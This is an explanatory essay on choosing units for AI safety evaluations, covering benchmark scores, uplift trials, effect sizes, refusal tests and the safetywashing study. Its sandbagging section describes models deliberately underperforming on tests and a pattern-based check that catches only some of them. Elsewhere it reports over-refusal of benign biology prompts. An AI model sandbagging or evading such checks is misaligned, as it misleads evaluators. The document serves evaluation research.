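# Choosing units for AI safety evaluation: benchmark scores, effect sizes and real-world harm

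## What the candidate units are and what each one measures

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests whether the model could cause serious harm or help someone cause it. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and independent groups run their own. Decision-makers generally receive the result as a number in some unit, such as the percentage of exam questions answered correctly, the number of people who finished a task, or deaths per year. The same model can look harmless in one unit and alarming in another. Most common units also measure something far removed from actual harm, which is what the decision is about.

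In an imagined case, a developer must decide whether to release a model that may help novices do something dangerous in a laboratory. Staff first ask the model 200 exam-style questions. They then recruit 200 novices and randomly assign 100 to use the model and a web browser, and 100 to use only the browser. Each novice attempts a harmless multi-step procedure, which graders score out of 100, with credit for partial progress. Analysts then estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how those attempts would end. The figures below are fictional.

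| Unit | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 80% (160 of 200 questions) | The model's answers, with no user involved |
| Standardised effect size | 0.30 (46 points against 40, standard deviation 20) | The gap between the groups, relative to the spread among novices |
| Test statistic | 2.1 for the gap in points | How far the gap exceeds what chance tends to produce |
| Completion rate | 12% with the model, 6% without | The share of novices who finish the whole procedure |
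| Uplift difference | 6 percentage points | Extra finishers per 100 novices |
| Uplift ratio | 2.0 | Finishers with the model for each finisher without it |
| Expected harm | 6 extra deaths a year | The analysts' estimate of the loss that release would add |

"Twice as many" sounds more serious than "six percentage points", though both describe 12 finishers against 6. The choice between comparing points scored and comparing finishers matters more. By convention, a test statistic of about 2 or more means that chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The gap in points scored passes that cut-off, but the gap in finishers gives a statistic of only 1.5. The developer could therefore truthfully report either a statistically significant benefit to novices or an inconclusive result from the same 200 people.

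### From model output to harm

A model can lead to harm in five steps: the model produces an output, the output helps a person perform better, the person completes a whole task, someone attempts an attack, and the attack does damage. Anyone who uses a measurement of one step to draw conclusions about the next adds an assumption that the measurement did not test.

A benchmark score belongs at the first link. It is the share of a fixed set of test items on which a model meets the scoring rule. Even at this link, a reader has to assume that the testers elicited the model's best performance. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from a biosecurity organisation, treats such scores as typically lower bounds, because better prompts, extra tools or further training can raise them.

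Assisted performance is the next link, and it depends on a user who has to know what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. The gap in points and the standardised effect size both measure assisted performance. Relying on them means assuming that the people in the study resemble the people one is worried about.

Completion rates, and the differences and ratios computed from them, describe the third link. Points can rise without more people finishing the task, because a novice who improves at nine of ten steps may still fail the tenth. For example, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or only the internet on basic wet-lab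 tasks for eight weeks. There were signs that the models helped with individual steps, but they had no significant effect on success across the three core tasks together. This surprised most of the domain experts and superforecasters who had made predictions. The result does not show that the models gave no help, and the way people used them may be part of the explanation, since 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though images might have helped the models troubleshoot. The trial also covers only models from mid-2025.

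No unit from a laboratory or a test set measures the fourth link. Whether anyone attempts an attack depends on how many people want to, what materials they can get, and whether having the model leads more of them to try. The last link depends on defences and luck. The imagined developer's analysts assumed two serious attempts a year, 6 extra completions per 100 attempts, a 1% chance that a completed task leads to a successful attack, and 5,000 deaths per successful attack. The product is 6 deaths a year. If the true chance is 0.1% rather than 1%, the estimate falls to 0.6 deaths a year, and a trial on novices would not reveal the error.

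Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, insist that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and not its output. A risk model links a capability result to expected harm through a chain of estimated quantities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out one of several proposed procedures for breaking this chain into measurable steps. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling by developers without defining it, and that experts have not agreed on what counts as state of the art.

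The test statistic doesn't belong to any one link in the chain, because an analyst can compute one wherever there are two groups to compare. It grows with the number of participants. With 800 novices instead of 200, the same six-point gap would give a statistic of about 4.2, even though the model would have helped each novice no more than before. The statistic measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, and analysts should never use it as a measure of the effect's size.

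### Terms that decide what a number means

A threat model describes who causes harm, by what steps and with what result. Researchers need one to decide whom to recruit and which task to set. The Active Site trial addressed one threat model, novices who attempt laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. A team of specialists designing something new is a different threat model and would need a harder study. Even within one threat model, researchers must narrow the scope to make a study possible. One of the sixteen practitioners interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on pathways that nobody studied.

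The baseline is what people achieve with the tools they would have without the model under test. The choice of baseline can change a result as much as the model can. If novices already had an older, freely available model, and 10% of them finished with it, the uplift difference would shrink from 6 points to 2 and the ratio from 2.0 to 1.2. Paskov and colleagues found that baselines varied widely. Some studies gave the comparison group basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or alternative software. The baseline also changes as AI spreads into everyday tools. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model adds little to the last while people's absolute capability keeps rising.

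Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they substitute a harmless or incomplete task, called a proxy task. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose to check proxies by measuring how similar tasks are to one another and requiring that performance on the proxy predict performance on similar tasks in new data. They suggest that proxy performance should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on those tasks. That is a low bar for a decision about catastrophe, and researchers must still judge whether results from safe tasks apply to the dangerous one.

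A confidence interval shows how much a result could have varied by chance. If many studies each calculated a 95% interval, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. For the imagined uplift difference of 6 points, the interval runs from about −2 to 14, and for the ratio, from about 0.8 to 5.1. The trial is therefore compatible with a model that slightly hinders novices and with one that multiplies their success fivefold. Many published benchmark results come without such an interval. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

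Sampling error is an easier problem than construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what people take it to capture. A very precise number can still measure the wrong thing. A construct is a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as "ability to help a novice in a laboratory". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. Tests of the same ability should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and their scores should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered some evidence of construct validity, and that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Trials with people also lose construct validity if the provider updates the model halfway through, or if the comparison group is limited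 to fewer tools than a real attacker would have.

### The competing meanings of "uplift"

"Uplift", the word that appears most often in discussions of dangerous capabilities, has no settled definition. Kelly and colleagues, in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), collected how organisations use it. RAND, a policy research institute, counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) used "uplift studies" to mean assessments of how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic's usage has a similar focus, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but does not specify how to measure uplift. OpenAI seldom used the word, but in a 2024 document used it to mean the improvement of one model version over another,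 with no human in the comparison. In marketing and machine learning, "uplift modelling" is a technique for working out which individuals respond most to a treatment.

"No significant uplift" may therefore refer to different quantities in two companies' documents. Vaccaro and colleagues introduce harmful capability uplift as the incremental change in a user's capacity to cause harm, which sounds like a difference, but then define it as a ratio, performance with the model divided by performance without it. When the baseline is zero, the ratio is infinite, and they propose treating this as a flag for a newly acquired capability.

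Kelly and colleagues would rather replace "uplift", which presupposes that AI helps, with "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or nil. Their objection is sound, but "uplift" is probably too well established to dislodge. A neutral definition mostly meets the objection: uplift is the change that access to a model causes in what people achieve, relative to the baseline, and it can be negative. "Uplift difference" and "uplift ratio" are the names for the two ways of expressing it.

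### The decision comes before the unit

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a test, since the purpose shapes every later choice. NIST's draft guidance also starts with this step, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that automated benchmarks cannot serve every objective. At least four decisions recur in safety work, and they need different numbers.

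Screening thirty models to see which deserve a closer look requires an inexpensive test that scores them all the same way. A benchmark score works well here because only the ranking matters. Tracking progress over several years requires a scale with a fixed reference point and room for higher scores, so a benchmark no longer works for this purpose once every new model scores 97%.

The standard for ruling out a danger is much stricter. The average effect matters little here compared with the largest effect the data still allow when testers use the best prompting and tools they can manage. If a developer would worry about an uplift difference of 10 points, the imagined trial does not rule out the danger, because its interval reaches 14 points. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask for studies large enough to detect the smallest worrying effect 95 times in 100, and for a formal test that the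 effect lies below a preset limit instead of a report of "no significant difference".

A filter that blocks dangerous requests also blocks some legitimate scientists, so a decision-maker weighing this safeguard needs to know how much harm it prevents. They can roughly compare the refused questions with extra completions, and in principle with expected harm, but not with a standardised effect size of 0.30.

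*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, after trial runs with volunteers, that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies and that a rich description of how people's behaviour changes is more useful. The argument rests partly on the premise that regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" choice. That premise may hold for early research on how people work with a model, but it does not fit release decisions, which Paskov and colleagues report that uplift studies increasingly inform.

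### Five criteria for judging a unit

Once the decision is fixed, five criteria help to judge a unit: relevance to harm, precision, comparability, cost and speed, and resistance to gaming. More relevant units are usually less precise. Expected deaths are highly relevant, but a realistic range for them may span several powers of ten. A benchmark with a thousand questions gives a score within a few percentage points but leaves four links of the chain unmeasured.

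A measure is comparable if the same number means the same thing across models, studies and years. Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio for its comparability, since it has no unit and can be placed beside ratios from different tasks. Ratios are only partly comparable, though, because the same ratio can come from very different absolute changes. If the share of people who finish a task rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, or from 10% to 50%, the ratio is 5 either way, but the first rise adds 4 people per thousand and the second adds 400.

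Specialists seem to disagree about cost. SecureBio says a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and a well-powered trial costs millions. METR gives $1.9 million for the Active Site trial, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two leading biology benchmarks. By these figures, a benchmark can cost about as much to build as a trial. But a tester can run an old benchmark on a new model for a fraction of the original cost, while a new trial needs new participants. Time is a harder constraint than money. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

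Gaming can raise or lower a result. If test answers leak into a model's training data, its score overstates its ability. A developer facing restrictions has an incentive to keep the score on a dangerous-capability test low while the ability grows. SecureBio adds that a model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Trials are harder to train for, but their designers can still reduce the measured uplift by choosing unskilled users, a short deadline or a well-equipped comparison group. Expected harm is the easiest to manipulate, because changing one guess in the chain can alter the total tenfold. An outsider can catch this only if the analysts publish every guess separately.

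## Reading a benchmark score

Two teams can put the same benchmark questions to the same model and report very different percentages. Whether a high percentage is good or bad also depends on the test.

### How answers become a percentage

The items in a benchmark may be exam questions, harmful requests or tasks to carry out on a computer. The safety benchmarks used in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) range from 100 to 11,435 items. An answer key is enough to score multiple-choice questions. For free text, testers may search the response for set phrases or have another language model judge it.

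Testers need a separate rule for scoring refusals. SecureBio found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on one SecureBio test, which covers laboratory work on especially dangerous pathogens. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and answers 7 of the other 10 correctly. It scores 7% if testers count refusals as wrong and 70% if they leave refusals out. The 7% score describes what an ordinary user would get. The 70% score is closer to a measure of the model's knowledge, but it is based on ten questions that may not be typical of the rest.

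Models also give different answers to the same question on different runs, so testers often run the whole test ten times and average. An average of 60% can mean that a model always gets 60% of the questions right and never the others, or that it gets every question right six times in ten. This matters for misuse, because a person can ask again. With three independent tries per question, the inconsistent model would produce at least one right answer on about 94% of questions, while the consistent one would stay at 60%. (The person would still have to recognise the right answer.)

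Finally, testers choose how long the model may reason and whether it may search the web or run code. A score without these details is hard to interpret.

### When a high score is good news

Dangerous-capability tests count correct answers to questions that matter for causing harm, so a high score is bad. Refusal tests count how often a model declines harmful requests, and misuse-resistance tests count how often it resists tricks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards. On both, a high score is good. A model can score high on capability and refusal together, which means it can provide harmful information but usually refuses to.

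*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tests refusal with 398 biology prompts that models should refuse for general users and 144 that they should answer. The second set is necessary because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first. Across 52 models, the share of dangerous prompts correctly refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 also had the lowest score on the prompts that models should answer, at 76.3%, while most models exceeded 98%. The questions it wrongly refused were mostly close to the boundary between what models should answer and what they should refuse, so this score is weak evidence of how it treats ordinary biology questions. "Compliance" usually means obeying a harmful request, but in BioTIER it means handling the prompt correctly, so high compliance is good.

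BioTIER counts a response as a failure to refuse if it contains the substance of what the user asked for, even if it also contains warnings or errors. The score is therefore an upper bound on how much information a user could get, and does not measure how much that information would help.

Refusal scores also go out of date quickly. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four leading models in July 2026, weeks after the first run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had fallen by 15 points and xAI's Grok 4.20 by 12. Only Claude Opus 4.8 held steady. A filter outside the model appears to account for much of Gemini's rise, since it went from making none of the refusals to making almost all of them. A refusal score therefore applies to a model and its filters on a particular date.

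Some scoring rules reward a model for giving the same answer every time. R-Judge is a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches). In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated the F1 of a model that always answers "unsafe". Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, its precision is 0.527 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 real models they tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. On balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

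### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is probably the most informative public benchmark of dangerous biological knowledge. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published it in 2025. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as why an experiment has failed. The writers aimed for questions that can't be answered from the internet and that draw on tacit knowledge, which people usually gain through practice. They left out overtly hazardous material.

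According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, an announcement of the test, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. By April 2026, SecureBio had measured a score of 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, the highest it had recorded and higher than that of any expert who had taken the test.

The expert average on VCT looks very low, partly because of the format. In the version the experts took, a question lists several statements, and a test-taker must select all the correct ones and none of the others. With five statements, there are 31 possible selections, so a guesser would succeed about 3% of the time. On an ordinary question with four options, a guesser would succeed 25% of the time, which is more than the experts managed on VCT, so VCT scores and multiple-choice scores are not comparable. The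 questions are also so specialised that some reach the limits of what experts agree on, as Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%. That margin is so small that it almost certainly covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. If the 322 questions are a sample of all the troubleshooting questions the writers could have asked, the 95% margin could be as wide as 5.5 points either way. The narrow margin is enough for checking whether a model's performance on this test has changed, but not for making claims about virology in general.

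Specialists with a browser average 22.1% on VCT, so a model that scores higher can pick out correct written advice on difficult virology problems more reliably than the average specialist. This is worrying because novices lack troubleshooting advice and cannot easily look it up. But these specialists do virology for a living despite their low average, so the score cannot directly measure laboratory competence. A written test also doesn't show whether a novice could use the advice, and the Active Site trial found no significant benefit to novices across its core tasks.

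Ho and Berg consider two objections from sceptics of the risk: that hands-on skill is the real obstacle, and that an attacker needs an expensive laboratory. They accept that written tests barely address either. But they think the first is somewhat overstated, because virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles. In answer to the second, they note that many people already have access to suitable facilities. VCT doesn't settle either question, but a high score should still shift the view of someone who thought models couldn't acquire any kind of tacit knowledge.

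### WMDP, LAB-Bench and what developers report

In a June 2025 review for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, Ho and Berg examined what eight developers had published about biological risk. They found no published results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological evaluations at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. The most common benchmarks were VCT, parts of LAB-Bench and parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP).

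WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Its makers wanted to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models. Ho and Berg compare many of the questions to a science quiz. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored about 87%, compared with 60% for human experts. This score shows that the model knows the theory, much of which a determined reader could find in textbooks.

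FutureHouse, a research organisation, built LAB-Bench to test whether models can serve as research assistants in biology. Its questions are closer to laboratory work than WMDP's, but they do not target dangerous work. In one part, ProtocolQA, models must find errors that FutureHouse inserted into published protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble real mistakes, and note that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

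By June 2025, leading models were close to the maximum on WMDP and LAB-Bench but not on VCT. SecureBio has since written more tests like these. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on molecular biology methods, 64.7% on work with dangerous pathogens and 53.2% on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. It beat every human expert on the first two tests and all but one on the third, and that expert had answered only two questions. The scores are low enough that the tests can still be used to compare future models, but comparing models with human experts on any of them now provides very little information.

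### Saturation and unequal questions

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together that chance could explain the differences. Models can beat experts on a benchmark before it is saturated. Ho and Berg think Anthropic confused the two in 2025, when it described VCT as saturated although the best score was 43.8%. Saturation can also happen below 100%, because some questions have wrong answer keys.

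Such errors are often hard to see until models become good enough to run into them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines CORE-Bench Hard, in which AI agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. Once scores neared the ceiling, the researchers read the agents' logs and found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks, and 20 tasks that an agent could solve by a shortcut, such as reading a result from an existing file. In the corrected version, with 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and the next four tied at 97.4%. The 95% interval for 97.4% runs from 86.8% to 99.5%, so the test can no longer rank these five agents by accuracy.

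A percentage score also gives every question equal weight. On a benchmark with 50 easy and 50 hard questions, one model might correctly answer all the easy questions and 10 hard ones, while another answers 35 easy and 25 hard. Both score 60%, but a developer worried about a model giving expert-level help should be more concerned about the second.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, accounts for differences between questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance of a correct answer is P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Discrimination describes how sharply the chance rises around that point. A question gives a²P(1 − P) of information about a model. For a question with a discrimination of 2, this is 1.0 when the model's ability matches the difficulty, but only 0.07 when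 the model is two units above it. A question that nearly every model gets right therefore provides almost no information about how they differ, though it costs as much to run as any other.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the method to 192 models and eight benchmarks of refusal, over-refusal and truthfulness. Within every benchmark, the most discriminating questions were roughly ten times as discriminating as the least. One factor accounted for 47% of the variation between models and three accounted for 77%, so no single "safety" ability explained the results. The researchers labelled the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". The third rests on the only two benchmarks that score responses by matching set phrases, so it may partly reflect the scoring rule.

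*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, from the AI security company Irregular, proposes a simple way to report results. Testers sort tasks into difficulty levels, run each task several times, plot the success rate at each level and report the level at which the curve crosses a preset rate, such as 10%. Irregular admits that this loses detail, but "succeeds one time in ten at level 4" is more useful to someone judging a threat than "62% overall". The method's usefulness depends on whether the levels reflect what is hard for a model, which may differ from what is hard for a person.

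### What a low score rules out

Ho and Berg argue that a low score on a test of dangerous capability is a good sign, while a high score is "highly ambiguous", because knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for helping a novice. A model that cannot answer questions about a laboratory method is unlikely to guide anyone through it, but a model that answers them all may still fail to help for many other reasons.

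A low benchmark score is evidence of low risk only if the harm requires the ability that the questions test. A model that fails questions only a few specialists could answer may still be useful to a beginner.

It also holds only if the testers got the model's best performance. Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the corrected CORE-Bench with the same reasoning setting but different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The model scored 51.3% with one scaffold and 94.9% with another. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% with the first scaffold, so that scaffold isn't poor for every model. If this had been a test of dangerous capability with a cut-off at 60%, a tester who used only the first scaffold would have wrongly cleared GPT-5.4. Refusals can also lower a score, so OpenAI switched off its biological content filter for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5. The model then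 refused no VCT questions.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to address because better tools do not remove it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect it from the pattern of responses. They told models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution, on all or part of a test. A model that changes its behaviour on only part of a test tends to fail some easy items while passing harder ones, which is improbable at any level of ability. The check caught at least 80% of these selective cases but also flagged 10% of normal models. If 5 models in 100 were sandbagging selectively, it would flag about 4 of them along with 9 or 10 normal ones. That is acceptable for deciding which models to examine again.

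A model that underperforms evenly looks like a less able model, and testers can catch it only by comparing its results with its earlier ones. The experiment is weak evidence that the check would expose a capable model concealing dangerous knowledge, because it used a refusal test, on which the instructed models made themselves look safer, and no model had chosen to hide what it knew.

So the asymmetry still holds, but more narrowly. A low score is reassuring when the harm depends on the tested ability, several scaffolds and prompts give similar results, refusals are rare and there is no sign of sandbagging. If these conditions haven't been checked, a low score should count for much less than a high one. SecureBio adds that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is far worse than wrongly suspecting a safe one.

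### The safetywashing study

Many safety benchmarks may measure general ability instead of safety, a concern that received wide attention in 2024. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Their main analysis covered 26 chat models. They converted the models' scores on 12 general benchmarks to a common scale and found the weighted combination along which the models differed most, which captured about 71% of the variation. Each model's value on this combination was its capabilities score. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, with all safety scores turned so that higher meant safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, from −100% (opposite) to 100% (identical).

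| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversations that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to misuse | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's view | −66.8% |
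| WMDP, biology | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they studied rose with capability. A developer could improve its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. The researchers recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capabilities, and warned that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

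The WMDP correlation with general capability is negative because the researchers inverted the score, so the negative sign means that more capable models know more hazardous biology. The researchers rightly concluded that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, since nobody can pass off a gain in hazardous knowledge as a gain in safety. But the correlation is so strong that WMDP ranks models almost as a general exam would, so it adds little for someone who wants to know whether a model is unusually dangerous in biology.

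The study calls a correlation low if it is below 40%. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 70%. The results near 80% are therefore much more reliable than the exact share of benchmarks above or below the 40% cutoff.

Wang and colleagues (2026) followed up with four benchmarks for AI agents and up to 22 newer models, and found that the correlation with capability can depend on the metric. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the share of safe records correctly labelled safe had a correlation of only 0.16. Ren and colleagues had found a similar gap between two measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, whose correlations with general ability were 95.5% and 20.1%. So it makes little sense to call a whole topic, such as truthfulness or calibration,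 "just capability".

The follow-up also shows how unstable such correlations are in small samples. The correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 in the first nine models. Two of the safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but it was 0.02 with 18. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the 2024 analysis on its original benchmarks, so its broad finding stands, though the models it tested are now old.

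### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still necessary despite these faults, because nothing else lets a tester put the same questions to dozens of models and repeat the test a few weeks later. Re-running BioTIER revealed large changes in three models' safeguards. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also cut the cost of running several benchmarks by 97% to 99% by choosing items one at a time according to the model's previous answers. About ten items were enough to recover the full score.

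Benchmarks can also detect small differences between models. When two models answer the same questions, repeated runs can reveal a difference of a point or two. SecureBio argues that a large set of good tests can together pick up subtle differences even if each test is noisy. When one test saturates, testers can continue the record on a harder one if some models have taken both.

Public benchmarks are also easier to check, because outsiders can usually read sample questions. Ho and Berg contrast this with a trial that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4. The trial's threshold for significant additional risk was five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100%.

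In an essay, SecureBio ranks evidence from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, benchmarks and other tests of models, trials that measure people's success in real laboratories, and any actual incidents or near misses. It compares tests of models to laboratory studies of a new drug, which cost far less than clinical trials and help researchers decide which drugs deserve one. SecureBio argues that people who dismiss such tests altogether demand a quality of evidence that the field cannot afford to collect as often as new models come out.

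That argument is persuasive for screening and tracking changes, but weaker for estimating danger, because a model's usefulness may jump at some level of ability while its scores rise smoothly. SecureBio gives the example of coding agents, which spread very quickly once they were good enough for everyday work, and says nobody can be sure where the equivalent point lies in biology.

SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that predict how much a model helps people in a real laboratory. Researchers would record where participants in a trial went wrong despite a model's help, find or write questions on the same problems, and check whether models that do better on the questions also help people more. They could then use a few expensive trials to interpret the results of many cheap tests. So far, SecureBio counts only the Active Site trial as large enough, and one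 trial covers too few models to show that any benchmark predicts uplift.

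## Calculating effect sizes and test statistics from a study

A trial with people produces two sets of results, one from people who had the model and one from people who did not. Researchers can compare them in at least five ways. In the formulas below, p₁ is the completion rate with the model and p₀ is the rate without it. M₁ and M₀ are the corresponding average scores, s is the standard deviation (how widely scores spread around the average), and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The last column uses the imagined trial of 200 novices.

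| Measure | Formula | Imagined trial |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift difference | p₁ − p₀, or M₁ − M₀ | 6 percentage points, or 6 rubric points |
| Uplift ratio | p₁ / p₀, or M₁ / M₀ | 2.0 for finishers, 1.15 for scores |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | 2.1 |
| Cohen's d | (M₁ − M₀) / s | 0.30 |
| t | (M₁ − M₀) / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)) | 2.1 |

If the groups' standard deviations differ, analysts usually pool them: s = √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)}. Some instead divide the difference in means by the control group's standard deviation alone, so analysts should state which s they used when they publish d.

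### Differences, ratios and odds

Odds are successes divided by failures. In the imagined trial, 12 people finished with the model and 88 did not, so the odds were 0.136. Without the model, the odds were 6 to 94, or 0.064. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.1, close to the uplift ratio of 2.0. The two ratios are close only when success is rare. If 60% of people succeed with a model and 30% without it, the uplift ratio is still 2.0 but the odds ratio is 3.5. Researchers use odds ratios anyway because logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them and lets analysts adjust for differences between participants and between questions.

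Readers can easily mistake an odds ratio for an uplift ratio. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared biology novices who could use several leading models of mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. The headline result was that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The researchers label this as an odds-ratio interval, and 4.16 also appears to be an odds ratio, because adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.4 times as high. The two ratios are fairly close because the baseline was low. From a baseline of 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise accuracy to 81%, or 1.6 times as many correct answers.

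Readers also need the baseline to interpret a statement about what a trial could have detected. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the write-up of the Active Site trial, reports that the study had about a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.0 on its core tasks. That odds ratio could mean a rise from 10% to 25%, or from 50% to 75%.

Differences and ratios can also rank the same results in opposite orders. Three of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used illustrate this.

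| Test | Without models | With models | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, a coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |

Zhang and colleagues present the fourfold rise on the pathogen test as the most extreme case, but VCT is more extreme by ratio and the coding task is more extreme by difference. Where models help novices most therefore depends on whether we compare ratios or differences, a choice the researchers didn't discuss. I would not read much into the exact order, since only 15 people attempted each coding task.

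### What t measures, and where to set the cut-off

Dividing the formula for t by the formula for d leaves only the group sizes, so with n people in each group, t = d × √(n/2). For a d of 0.5, t is about 1.1 with 10 people per group and 3.5 with 100. For a d of 0.1, t is about 2.2 with 1,000 people per group. A trial of a useful model with 10 people per group would therefore fail a significance test that a trial of a nearly useless model with 1,000 per group would pass.

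The usual cut-off of about 2 gives a false alarm in 5% of tests on a model that has no effect. Specialists disagree about whether this is too lenient or too strict. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims about what AI causes, because early false positives would set bad precedents in a young field. That rate raises the cut-off to about 2.8 in a large trial. Vaccaro and colleagues consider the usual cut-off too strict for dangerous capabilities, because overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm.

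The disagreement grows when a study tests many outcomes at once. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so with 20 tests the cut-off for the test statistic rises from about 2 to about 3. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks and want researchers to publish results with and without them. That seems right for a test meant to rule out danger, because strict cut-offs protect against false alarms, and a developer who wants to release a model has little need of that protection.

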